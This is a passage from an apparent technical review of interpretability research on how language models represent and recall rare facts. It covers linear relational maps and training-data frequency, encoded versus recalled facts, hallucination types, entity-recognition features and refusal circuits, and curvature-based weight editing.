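One such relation links stars to their constellations. A star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data. Given five examples in the prompt, the model still names the right constellation 84 percent of the time. The causality score is 44 percent, 40 points lower, while the average difference between accuracy and causality for the finished model is 11 points. Only one other relation, from products to the companies that make them, has an accuracy far above its causality score, and it is also infrequent.

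Accuracy and linearity usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.74 in OLMo-7B, but the stars suggest that a model can know a relation well without a linear map for it. The model must be finding many of the right constellations in some way that the linear map does not capture. A large answer set may explain the poor linear fit for chief executives, but it is unlikely to explain the poor fit for stars, because the stars in the dataset share only about 31 constellations.

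The model may be inferring the constellation from the star's name. The dataset includes names such as "rho01 Cnc", and "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer. A model that has learned these abbreviations need not have memorised anything about the individual star. This shortcut would be like the ones Saynova and colleagues found for people's names, and it would explain how so few co-occurrences could be enough. It would also be a separate mechanism, but other rare facts would not share it because it depends on how astronomers name stars.

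Another possibility is that the method reads the activation at the wrong position. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, examined what a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, associates with a subject before it reads a specific question about it. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the strongest associations were "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", because the end of the name had brought up computer-controlled machine tools. An LRE reads the activation at the end of the name, so it would have little information about the star. The full model can also use the examples in the prompt, which show that the subject is a star.

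This result is harder to reconcile with the shared-mechanism hypothesis. If the model used the same linear step for stars as for capitals, only with more noise, its accuracy on stars should have been lower too. A simple first test would be to separate stars whose names contain their constellation from those whose names do not, such as Arcturus.

### From relations to single facts

The thresholds apply to whole relations, because Merullo and colleagues averaged both the counts and the causality scores over all the pairs in a relation. Suppose a relation has 100 pairs, of which five co-occur 20,000 times each and the other 95 only 100 times each. The average count is 1,095, just above OLMo-7B's threshold, although nearly all the pairs are far below it. If the average causality score exceeds 0.9, the map must work for most of the rare pairs too. A rare fact could then have a linear representation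 because it belongs to a relation with a few very common pairs.

A second experiment by Merullo and colleagues comes closer to individual facts. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate how often a term occurs in the language model's training data. Its inputs were faithfulness and causality scores, the language model's accuracy, and the probability the language model assigned to the right answer. They always tested the forest on a relation it had not seen. On OLMo-7B, about 70 percent of its estimates for answer terms were within a factor of ten of the true count, roughly 30 points better than estimates based on accuracy and probability alone.

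They then fitted the random forest on one model and tested it on another, because this is how the method would have to be used on a model whose training data is secret. The table shows the percentage of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Count to estimate | Fitted on | Tested on | With LRE scores | With probabilities and accuracy only | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
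| Answer alone | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 65 | 42 | 31 |
| Answer alone | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 49 | 41 | 41 |
| Subject and answer together | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 76 | 66 | 57 |
| Subject and answer together | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 68 | 60 | 67 |

Most of these figures have standard deviations of around 10 points. The LRE scores improve predictions most for answer frequency in GPT-J. For co-occurrence counts in OLMo-7B, predictions that use them are no better than always guessing the mean. Merullo and colleagues point out that these counts cluster tightly around their mean, which makes that guess hard to beat. Co-occurrence was still the measure that best matched linearity across relations, but the linearity of a single pair is a weak guide to how often that pair co-occurs.

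Some of the random forest's estimates were very good, but others were far off. For Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, it estimated 59 occurrences, and the true count was 48. For Boötes, the constellation of Arcturus, it estimated 974,550, and the true count was 2,817. Estimates for the same answer can also vary with the subject. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times, but the random forest estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when the subject was Prince Harry.

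Rohweder and colleagues made a small comparison of common and less common subjects within the same relation, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B gave both cities correctly. Nine came from the original dataset, and the other 13 are rarer in text. The linear map for capitals worked for seven of the nine and five of the 13, and the map for largest cities had the same totals. When the maps failed, they sometimes returned the country's name, as with Kazakhstan, or a famous city associated with it, such as Paris for Morocco.

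This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding at the level of single facts. The model answered every question correctly, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference. With so few countries, though, a gap this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The less common group also included Switzerland and Vietnam, which are not obscure.

### What else differs between relations

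Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions, because that would require retraining models on altered data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency also predicts which facts OLMo recalls, a pattern that appears early in training. Linearity and recall therefore both correlate with frequency, but correlation alone cannot show whether frequency affects linearity directly.

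*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports an experiment that controlled frequency by inserting examples of chosen tasks into OLMo's training data at set rates. The trained models had between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Task features were better represented in larger models and when the tasks were more frequent. This makes a causal effect of frequency more plausible, but the experiment tested tasks rather than facts and did not use LREs.

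Rohweder and colleagues also come closest to replicating the correlation. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at only 0.46. The frequency of the answer alone correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.57, while the frequency of the subject hardly mattered. In the earlier study, co-occurrence had clearly correlated more strongly than either frequency. The results are not directly comparable, since the newer study uses a different model and score. Its relations also include stereotypes, such as the religion a first name suggests, for which co-occurrence is a poorer measure of how often the link is stated in the text.

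An "entity lens" built by Rohweder and colleagues predicted faithfulness better than any of these counts. It applies averaged Jacobians to a subject's activation in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", and its score is based on how highly it ranks the answer the model gives when asked about a particular relation. The lens uses neither the relation nor its possible answers, yet its score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. The correlation was positive in all seven models they tested, though it fell as low as 0.43 in GPT-J.

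Their explanation is that a linear map works when the answer is salient, meaning that the subject readily evokes it, as France evokes Paris. Frequent co-occurrence could be one cause of salience, in which case frequency would affect linearity indirectly. A star may evoke its constellation much less readily. When the model wrote freely about the stars in the dataset, it mentioned the right constellation 48 percent of the time, but the lens ranked it among the top five tokens for only 6 percent.

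The number of possible answers also affects the scores. In the same study, the maps from people to their mothers and fathers, where nearly every person has a different answer, matched the model only 7 percent of the time. The map from landmarks to continents, where 189 landmarks share each answer on average, matched it 92 percent of the time. When there are few possible answers, a map can score well even if the subject's activation contains little information about the answer.

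*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that LREs in GPT-J matched the model 95 percent of the time for relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, and 61 percent of the time for other relations. Word forms may also be more frequent than facts about entities, so frequency may explain part of this gap. This suggests that a fair test of frequency should compare common and rare pairs within one relation.

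### Why frequency might produce linear structure

An explanation already existed for word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older language models assigned to each word. With these vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, worked out when this kind of arithmetic should succeed. Under idealised conditions, a set of word pairs can share a single offset only if every pair (*x*, *y*) has the same value of

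csPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] + log p(x, y)

This equals log [p(x | y) p(y | x)], so it measures how strongly the two words predict each other. The theorem adds two conditions on how the pairs relate, but none of the conditions requires the pairs to be frequent. Frequency matters because real vectors only approximate the statistics of the text. Training penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily, so rare pairs have more noise.

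In vectors trained on Wikipedia, analogies between well-known countries and their capitals were correct 95.4 percent of the time, and those pairs had a median of 3,436.5 co-occurrences. Analogies between countries and their currencies, with a median of 19, were correct 9.2 percent of the time. But adjectives and their opposites reached 55.4 percent with a median of only 49, while cities and their states reached 74.4 percent with a median of 4,483. The theory is a version of the shared-mechanism hypothesis in which all pairs have the same geometry but rare ones have more noise.

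In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) extended the question to models that predict the next token. They treat a concept, such as male or female, as a variable with two values. If the model gives the two values the same relative odds in every context that leaves the concept open, then changing the concept shifts every word's representation in the same direction, apart from some directions that the proof sets aside. The condition concerns ratios of probabilities, so a rare concept could satisfy it too.

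They also studied gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights. For a simplified part of the training problem, they proved that gradient descent gradually aligns these shifts even when the odds do not match. The proof applies in the limit as the number of training steps grows to infinity. A rare concept receives few relevant updates, so its shifts might still be poorly aligned when training ends, but the theorem does not cover that case.

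Direct co-occurrence may not be necessary for a linear relation to form. Word analogies survive even when researchers remove from the training text every co-occurrence of the pairs that illustrate them, such as "king" and "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this with a model in which each word has a set of attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. The logarithm of the co-occurrence statistics is then a sum over attributes, and changing one attribute shifts every word's vector by the same offset. Training can recover that offset from the other words that appear near "king" and "queen".

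This explanation fits broad attributes such as gender or nationality. It would not easily extend to the name of someone's mother, which a model cannot learn from the surrounding words if no text connects the two people. That might help explain why the maps for parents and chief executives fail.

The maps also seem to pick out broad attributes. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps gave correct answers more than 70 percent of the time for a relation they had not come from. The researchers concluded that the maps extract coarse properties, such as which country something belongs to, or whether it is a capital city or a dish. Similarly, when Rohweder and colleagues combined the *b* from the capital-city map with the *W* from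 the largest-city map, the hybrid named 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original capital-city map.

If related relations share much of their structure, counting the pairs of one relation at a time is too narrow, because a rarely stated relation could have a good linear map if the model learned the underlying property from many other facts. A later weight-editing study used the same dataset to examine which directions in the weights rare facts depend on.

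### More often linear, or easier to find?

Merullo and colleagues leave open whether linear representations of common concepts are "more prevalent in models or simply easier to identify". They may be easier to identify because the LRE method estimates a map from eight subjects, at one layer and one token, and a rare name is more likely to spread over several tokens or to resemble a better-known one. Rohweder and colleagues found, for example, that the name of the actor Barry Sobel brought up associations that belong to the rabbi Henry Sobel.

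Small technical choices can also change the results. OLMo-3's tokenizer puts a separate space token before a year, so the maps for presidents' birth and election years at first scored 100 percent by predicting only a space. Including those two faulty scores would have reduced the entity lens's correlation from 0.74 to 0.42. For universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, which earns credit without identifying the institution.

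A more sensitive method finds linear structure that LREs miss, which supports the idea that LREs understate how much structure is linear. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the model's activation for a text alone to reproduce the probabilities the model gives when a question about the text is added. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with questions about a sentence's tense, language, truthfulness and subjectivity, none of which involve rare facts.

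The probe could help explain the low causality score for stars, since it needs a fixed list of possible answers and there are only 88 constellations. If the probe reproduced the model's answers for stars it had not trained on, the low score would look like a limitation of the LRE method. The probe would be much harder to use for people's mothers, because almost every person has a different answer and the probe would have no training example of the right one.

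## What happens when a model is asked about an obscure subject

Models often answer questions about obscure subjects wrongly or refuse to answer, and most studies of circuits and linear maps leave out these cases. Calderon and colleagues designed a test to tell whether a model never stored a fact or stored it but failed to retrieve it. Other researchers have compared what happens inside a model when it reads familiar and unfamiliar names.

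### Stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues call a fact encoded if a model can reproduce it after reading the text that leads up to it on Wikipedia. One of their facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. The model reads the start of the band's article, which names the other three founders and stops at the words "along with bassist". It then has to continue the text. In a second version, the passage ends with a direct question about the bassist. The fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in either version.

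The fact counted as known only if the model could also state it without the passage. The researchers asked the model four short questions, two about who the bassist was and two about which band Paterson formed with three former members of the group Friends Again. They sampled eight responses to each question. The model passed a question if more than half of the gradable responses were right, and it had to pass all four.

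The test is behavioural and needs no access to activations or weights, so it works on commercial models. However, "encoded" means only that a suitable context brings out the fact. A passage could also help a model guess a fact it had never stored. To limit this, the researchers chose answers that are hard to guess and, in the encoding test, did not let the models think before answering.

One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, in percent, were as follows.

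| | Most popular fifth | Least popular fifth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with or without thinking | 95.9 | 83.4 | 12.5 |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model encoded and directly recalled about 84 percent of the popular facts and 60 percent of the rare ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the share for rare facts would have risen only to 63 percent. By this measure, nearly all of the difference comes from recall.

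Small models encode fewer facts than large ones. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85 percent at one billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. For the three smallest Gemma models, the gap between popular and rare facts was not clearly larger in recall than in encoding. Most interpretability research uses models of about this size, which may lack many of the rare facts that Gemini 3 Pro has stored.

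### A loose test and a strict one

The gaps between popular and rare facts in encoding and recall can't be compared directly, because a model needs to pass only one of two questions for encoding but all four for recall. Suppose a model passes any single question 96 percent of the time for popular facts and 89 percent of the time for rare ones, with or without a passage. If the outcomes were independent, it would pass at least one of two questions 99.8 percent of the time for popular facts and 98.8 percent for rare ones. It would pass all four 85 percent of the time for popular facts and 63 percent for rare ones. The same seven-point difference on each question would produce a one-point gap in encoding and a 22-point gap in recall.

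This example exaggerates the effect because real outcomes are not independent, and a model that can answer a question can usually answer a rewording of it. The direction of the question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74 percent when they reversed it. Comparing popular and rare facts on one kind of question, with and without the passage, would give a fairer estimate of how much harder rare facts are to recall.

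The scoring does not undermine the finding that Gemini 3 Pro has stored many rare facts it fails to recall directly. When allowed to think first, the model passed the strict test on 83 percent of the encoded rare facts, and it could hardly have done that by guessing. However, these facts are only moderately rare, since each comes from a Wikipedia article with an introduction of at least 50 words.

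### What thinking recovers

Thinking, in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers, raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. This is true of the gain in points, but rare facts also left more room for improvement. Of the facts that the model had failed to recall directly, thinking recovered about 73 percent of the popular ones and only 55 percent of the rare ones.

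Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but less than 20 percent of those not encoded. Answers to the same question also became more consistently correct, so the gain did not come only from more varied guesses. In GPT-4.1-mini and the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and thought only when prompted to, thinking did not narrow the popularity gap.

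It is surprising that thinking helps, because recalling a band's bassist involves no chain of reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons it helps Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on a second set, EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

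The second cause is that related facts act as cues. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model at first gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when the prompt listed the first nine. Meaningless text of similar length did not help.

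These results fit the shared-mechanism hypothesis. A rare name might be a weak cue for a fact the model stores in the ordinary way, and related facts would strengthen the cue. But the results do not rule out a separate mechanism, because a model that recalls popular facts in one step and has to reconstruct rare ones from related facts would also benefit from thinking. Gekhman and colleagues did not report their results by popularity, so it is unknown whether rare facts depend more on cues than common ones do.

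Cues can also mislead. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71 percent of the time when every fact in the model's thinking was correct, and 32 percent when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the answer, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. A model probably makes up more of what it writes about an obscure subject, which might explain why thinking recovers a smaller share of rare facts.

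Even the figures measured with thinking may understate what models have stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason do not use their best reasoning for recall by default and that further training can improve it.

### Wrong answers with and without a link to the subject

A behavioural test cannot show what a model does when it gets an obscure subject wrong. Cheang and colleagues examined this in two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using 12,293 questions about real people in Wikidata. The questions asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The researchers sorted the answers into three classes:

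- correct answers, which they call factual associations
- wrong answers that depend strongly on the subject, which they call associated hallucinations
- wrong answers that depend on the subject only weakly, which they call unassociated hallucinations

"Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an associated error. It is false, but Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", the error is unassociated.

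To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

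The threshold is rather high, because many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers. Some errors that Cheang and colleagues call unassociated may therefore depend on the subject as much as those correct answers do.

The mix of answers changed sharply with popularity, which the researchers measured by monthly page views and divided into three bins. In the lowest bin, 1 percent of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were associated errors, 94 percent were unassociated errors, and the rest were correct. In the highest bin, 14 percent were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors. Associated errors therefore made up only about three in ten errors even for popular people, and about one in a hundred for obscure people.

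### Why some errors resemble correct recall

Associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the model. In the standard account, the model first enriches its representation of the subject, and attention then extracts the answer. A popular name has a rich representation with strong links to many people and places. If the strongest link is to the wrong person or place, the model can extract that wrong answer by the same steps as a correct one.

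A model has less information to extract from an obscure name. In LLaMA-3-8B's middle layers, the subject activations for unassociated errors were about 5 percent smaller than for correct answers, while those for associated errors were about the same size. Attention also carried less information from the subject to the end of the prompt, so the final activations for different obscure people stayed fairly similar. At layer 25, their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point in the same direction, was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. The model was completing much the same sentence for every obscure person, and it spread its probabilities over many plausible names or dates.

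Some of this similarity follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the classes. They selected associated errors for their dependence on attention to the subject, so we would expect strong attention from the subject. Their measurements of the activations at the subject and at the end of the prompt provide evidence that depends less on this definition.

A refusal experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model declined 82 percent of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28 percent of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5 percent of those it had previously answered correctly. The training therefore did not separate associated errors from correct answers.

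But the comparison confounds correctness with popularity, because correct answers mostly concern popular people and unassociated errors mostly concern obscure ones. Classifiers trained on LLaMA-3-8B's activations separated the two groups with a score of 0.91 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Page views alone separated them with a score of 0.87, so the classifiers may mainly be detecting how familiar the name is.

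Correct answers about obscure people would be the most useful group for comparing common and rare facts. The lowest popularity bin contained about 200 of them if the three bins were the same size, but Cheang and colleagues did not analyse them separately. A shared mechanism would be supported if the activations for these answers looked like those for correct answers about famous people. If they looked more like the activations for unassociated errors, the model might be guessing or reaching the right answer some other way.

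### Features that respond to unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features, on the 2-billion and 9-billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They later repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model about several attributes of each, such as a film's director and release date. An entity was known if the model got at least two attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the entities in between. For each feature, they then calculated how often it was active on the last token of the names in each group:

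unknown score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

The known score is the same difference with the sign reversed. To find features that worked for every type of entity, the researchers compared each feature's lowest score across the four types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. The best features were in the middle layers.

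The researchers also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. In the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, strengthening the unknown feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The autoencoder had been trained on the base model, which had not yet learned to refuse, so the later training apparently used a signal that already existed.

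This signal also affects recall. Attention heads that extract the subject's attributes attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and strengthening the known feature increased it. The effect was less consistent in the larger Gemma model. Its top unknown feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-best feature did so in nine.

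The features might instead respond to unusual strings of tokens, since obscure names tend to be harder to predict. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the predictability of the token, with no value above 0.07. The features therefore seem to respond to rare entities, not just rare tokens.

These features are far from perfect detectors, though. On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the unknown feature was active for 53 percent of titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55 percent in the larger one and 76 percent in Llama. The known feature was active for 6, 22 and 13 percent, respectively.

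### Refusal as the default

Researchers at Anthropic later proposed a circuit that connects such features to refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin (apparently an invented name) plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of that person. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

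In their account, the model refuses by default. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Any name also tends to activate features for unfamiliar names, which also promote refusal. A familiar name activates features for known entities and known answers, and these suppress the refusal features. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate any features that would suppress them, so the model declines.

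The researchers tested this by intervening on the features. When they strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

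The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and inhibiting them eventually produced a refusal. The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The Karpathy answer resembles Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, because the paper belongs to the right field and the name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal.

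### Names that are rare and names the model has never seen

These studies mean different things by an obscure subject.

| Work | Obscure subjects | Could the model have stored the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | Subjects of little-viewed Wikipedia pages | Yes, and the encoding test checks this |
| Cheang and colleagues | Real people with few page views | Yes, but the study does not check |
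| Ferrando and colleagues, main experiments | Real entities about which the model got every attribute wrong | Yes, but the study does not check |
| Ferrando and colleagues, additional test | Songs released after the training data ended | Probably not |
| Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku | An apparently invented athlete and a lesser-known researcher | Not for the athlete, possibly for the researcher |

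An invented name has a pretraining frequency of zero. When a model refuses to say which sport the fictional Michael Batkin plays, it has no fact to recall, so the experiment doesn't show how it would recall a rare one. Ferrando and colleagues also used invented names to illustrate their features, including a player called Wilson Brown and a film called "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the known feature for Wilson Brown made the model invent a birthplace, but any birthplace it gave would have been made up, because he does not exist.

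The real entities are more informative, but Ferrando and colleagues chose them because the model got everything about them wrong. They acknowledge that the model may have known about some of them without recalling the attributes they asked for. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that this could be common even in small models. More than a third of the facts that Gemma 3 4B did not directly know by their strict test were still encoded.

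Excluding the middle group also removed many of the entities most relevant to this report. A person about whom a model can recall exactly one fact is typical of the long tail. It would be useful to know whether the known feature is weakly active for such a person, as it was in Claude 3.5 Haiku for Karpathy, or switches on only above some level of familiarity.

### How far the findings agree

Cheang et al. and Ferrando et al. used different models and methods, but both found that attention extracts less information from an obscure name than from a familiar one. In experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name also switched off a refusal. None of these findings requires a separate mechanism for recalling rare facts. The refusal features affect whether the model answers, and the known and unknown features affect the same attention heads that extract attributes of famous entities.

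A refusal switch complicates the shared-mechanism hypothesis's prediction that performance declines gradually. In a chat model, a gradual decline in familiarity could still produce a sudden change from answers to refusals. Tests for a sudden drop in performance should therefore use base models, or measure the probability of the right answer even when the model refuses.

The studies seem to disagree about whether models have stored facts about obscure subjects. Cheang and colleagues interpret unassociated errors as a sign that the model has learned little about the subject, whereas Calderon and colleagues find that leading models have stored most rare facts. Model size may explain much of the disagreement, since LLaMA-3-8B probably lacks many facts that Gemini 3 Pro has. But the measurements on LLaMA cannot show whether the model never stored a fact or stored it but attention failed to extract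 it, because they would look much the same in both cases.

Ferrando and colleagues' method could help settle this. Researchers could select real but obscure entities whose facts an open model can complete from a Wikipedia passage but cannot recall from a short question. They could then strengthen the known feature and count correct answers. If the model gave more correct answers, that would mean a weak recognition signal had been blocking recall of facts the ordinary mechanism could retrieve. If it only invented more answers, recognition would not be the main obstacle, and recalling the fact might depend on a cue that the name alone does not provide.

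## Weight directions that rare facts depend on

A model's weights, like its activations, can be split into directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the weight directions that few inputs seemed to use. The edited model reasoned about as well as before but recalled fewer facts, with much larger losses for some types of fact than for others. The work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Merullo also led the earlier study of linear maps and frequency.

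### Why averaging reverses the pattern

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a text. Training adjusts the weights until small changes no longer reduce the loss much. Curvature measures how fast the loss rises if the weights then move in a given direction. Let θ be the weights, *d* a direction of length 1, ε the size of the step and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Near a minimum,

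L(θ + εd) ≈ L(θ) + ½ε² dᵀHd

The curvature along *d* is *d*ᵀ*Hd*. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 if it is 1.

Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, because a small change to the relevant weights is enough to stop the model from recalling it. When Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples, the pattern reversed. Directions that many inputs share stay curved on average, while those that serve a single input look almost flat. Across a thousand texts, for example, a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1, while a direction with a curvature of 100 for one memorized text and zero for the other 999 averages only 0.1.

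The average also depends on how many texts state a fact. If ten of the thousand texts stated the same fact and relied on the second direction, that direction's average curvature would be 1, the same as the shared direction's.

### The K-FAC approximation

A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), a shortcut that other researchers had developed to make training more efficient. K-FAC approximates the Fisher information matrix, *F*. For a language model, *F* equals the average curvature of the loss over next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions.

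Let *a* be the activation that enters the weight matrix, and *g* the gradient at its output, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each output number. K-FAC estimates

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]

E stands for an average over a sample of text, and ⊗ (the Kronecker product) multiplies every entry of *G* by the whole of *A*. In the example above, *A* has 16 million entries and *G* has 100 million, which is manageable. The drawback is that the method treats activations and gradients as if they varied independently.

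*A* and *G* each have a set of principal directions, called eigenvectors. An eigenvector *v*ⱼ of *A* is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue μⱼ measures how strongly the sample text activates it. An eigenvector *u*ᵢ of *G* is a pattern in the output, and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to it. Each pair of eigenvectors defines one piece of the weight matrix, with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ:

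W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The edit ranks the pairs by λᵢμⱼ, keeps pairs from the top until they reach a chosen share of the total, and sets the other coefficients to zero. Suppose the λ values are 5 and 1 and the μ values are 4 and 0.5. The four products are 20, 4, 2.5 and 0.5, totaling 27. The first pair makes up 74 percent of that, so an edit that keeps at least 60 percent would discard the other three. The ranking ignores the size of *C*ᵢⱼ, so the edit can remove a strong piece of the matrix if the sample text rarely uses it.

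### What the model lost

Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens. They then edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60 percent of the curvature. They chose these settings by checking how well each candidate suppressed memorized passages. A passage from the training data counted as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly.

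The table shows what percentage of its original performance the model kept on each kind of task, with one example of each.

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept | Example | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 | Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Open-book questions | 93–99 | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86 | TriviaQA without the page | 78.0 | 64.8 |
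| Arithmetic | 66–74 | GSM8K word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Memorized text | 3–16 | Historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |

The two TriviaQA results suggest that the edit mainly damaged recall, since the model could still answer most of the questions when given the source. Among the closed-book sets, PopQA had the largest drop, to 74 percent of its original score. The subjects in PopQA vary widely in fame, but the set also differs from TriviaQA in other ways.

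The arithmetic errors were similarly specific. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell by about a third, while its score on computer science questions stayed the same.

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8 (lower is better). This general damage probably does not explain the loss of facts. BalancedSubnet, a method that learns from examples of memorized text which weights to switch off, raised perplexity to 23.6 but preserved 97 percent of the PopQA score and 98 percent of the TriviaQA score. The comparison is imperfect because BalancedSubnet is trained to protect performance on ordinary text. Removing an equally large but random part of the weights would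 be a better control.

### Common relations and company chief executives

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited model on 26 factual relations from the dataset used for linear maps. Accuracy on the relations they classed as most frequent, such as countries and their largest cities, rose or fell by at most a few points. Accuracy on companies and their chief executives, one of the least frequent relations, fell by 78 percent. If the original model had named 50 chief executives correctly, the edited one would have named about 11.

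The order of the relations is only a rough guide to frequency. Merullo and colleagues ranked them by how readily each relation's linear structure formed in the first OLMo model, which had different training data. Linearity did correlate with co-occurrence in that model, but chief executives may be a special case, because the large number of possible answers may also prevent a good linear map. Companies also change their chief executives, so the training text may link one company to several names. But a large answer set cannot fully explain the drop, because the relation between lead singers and their bands has almost as many answers as subjects and barely changed.

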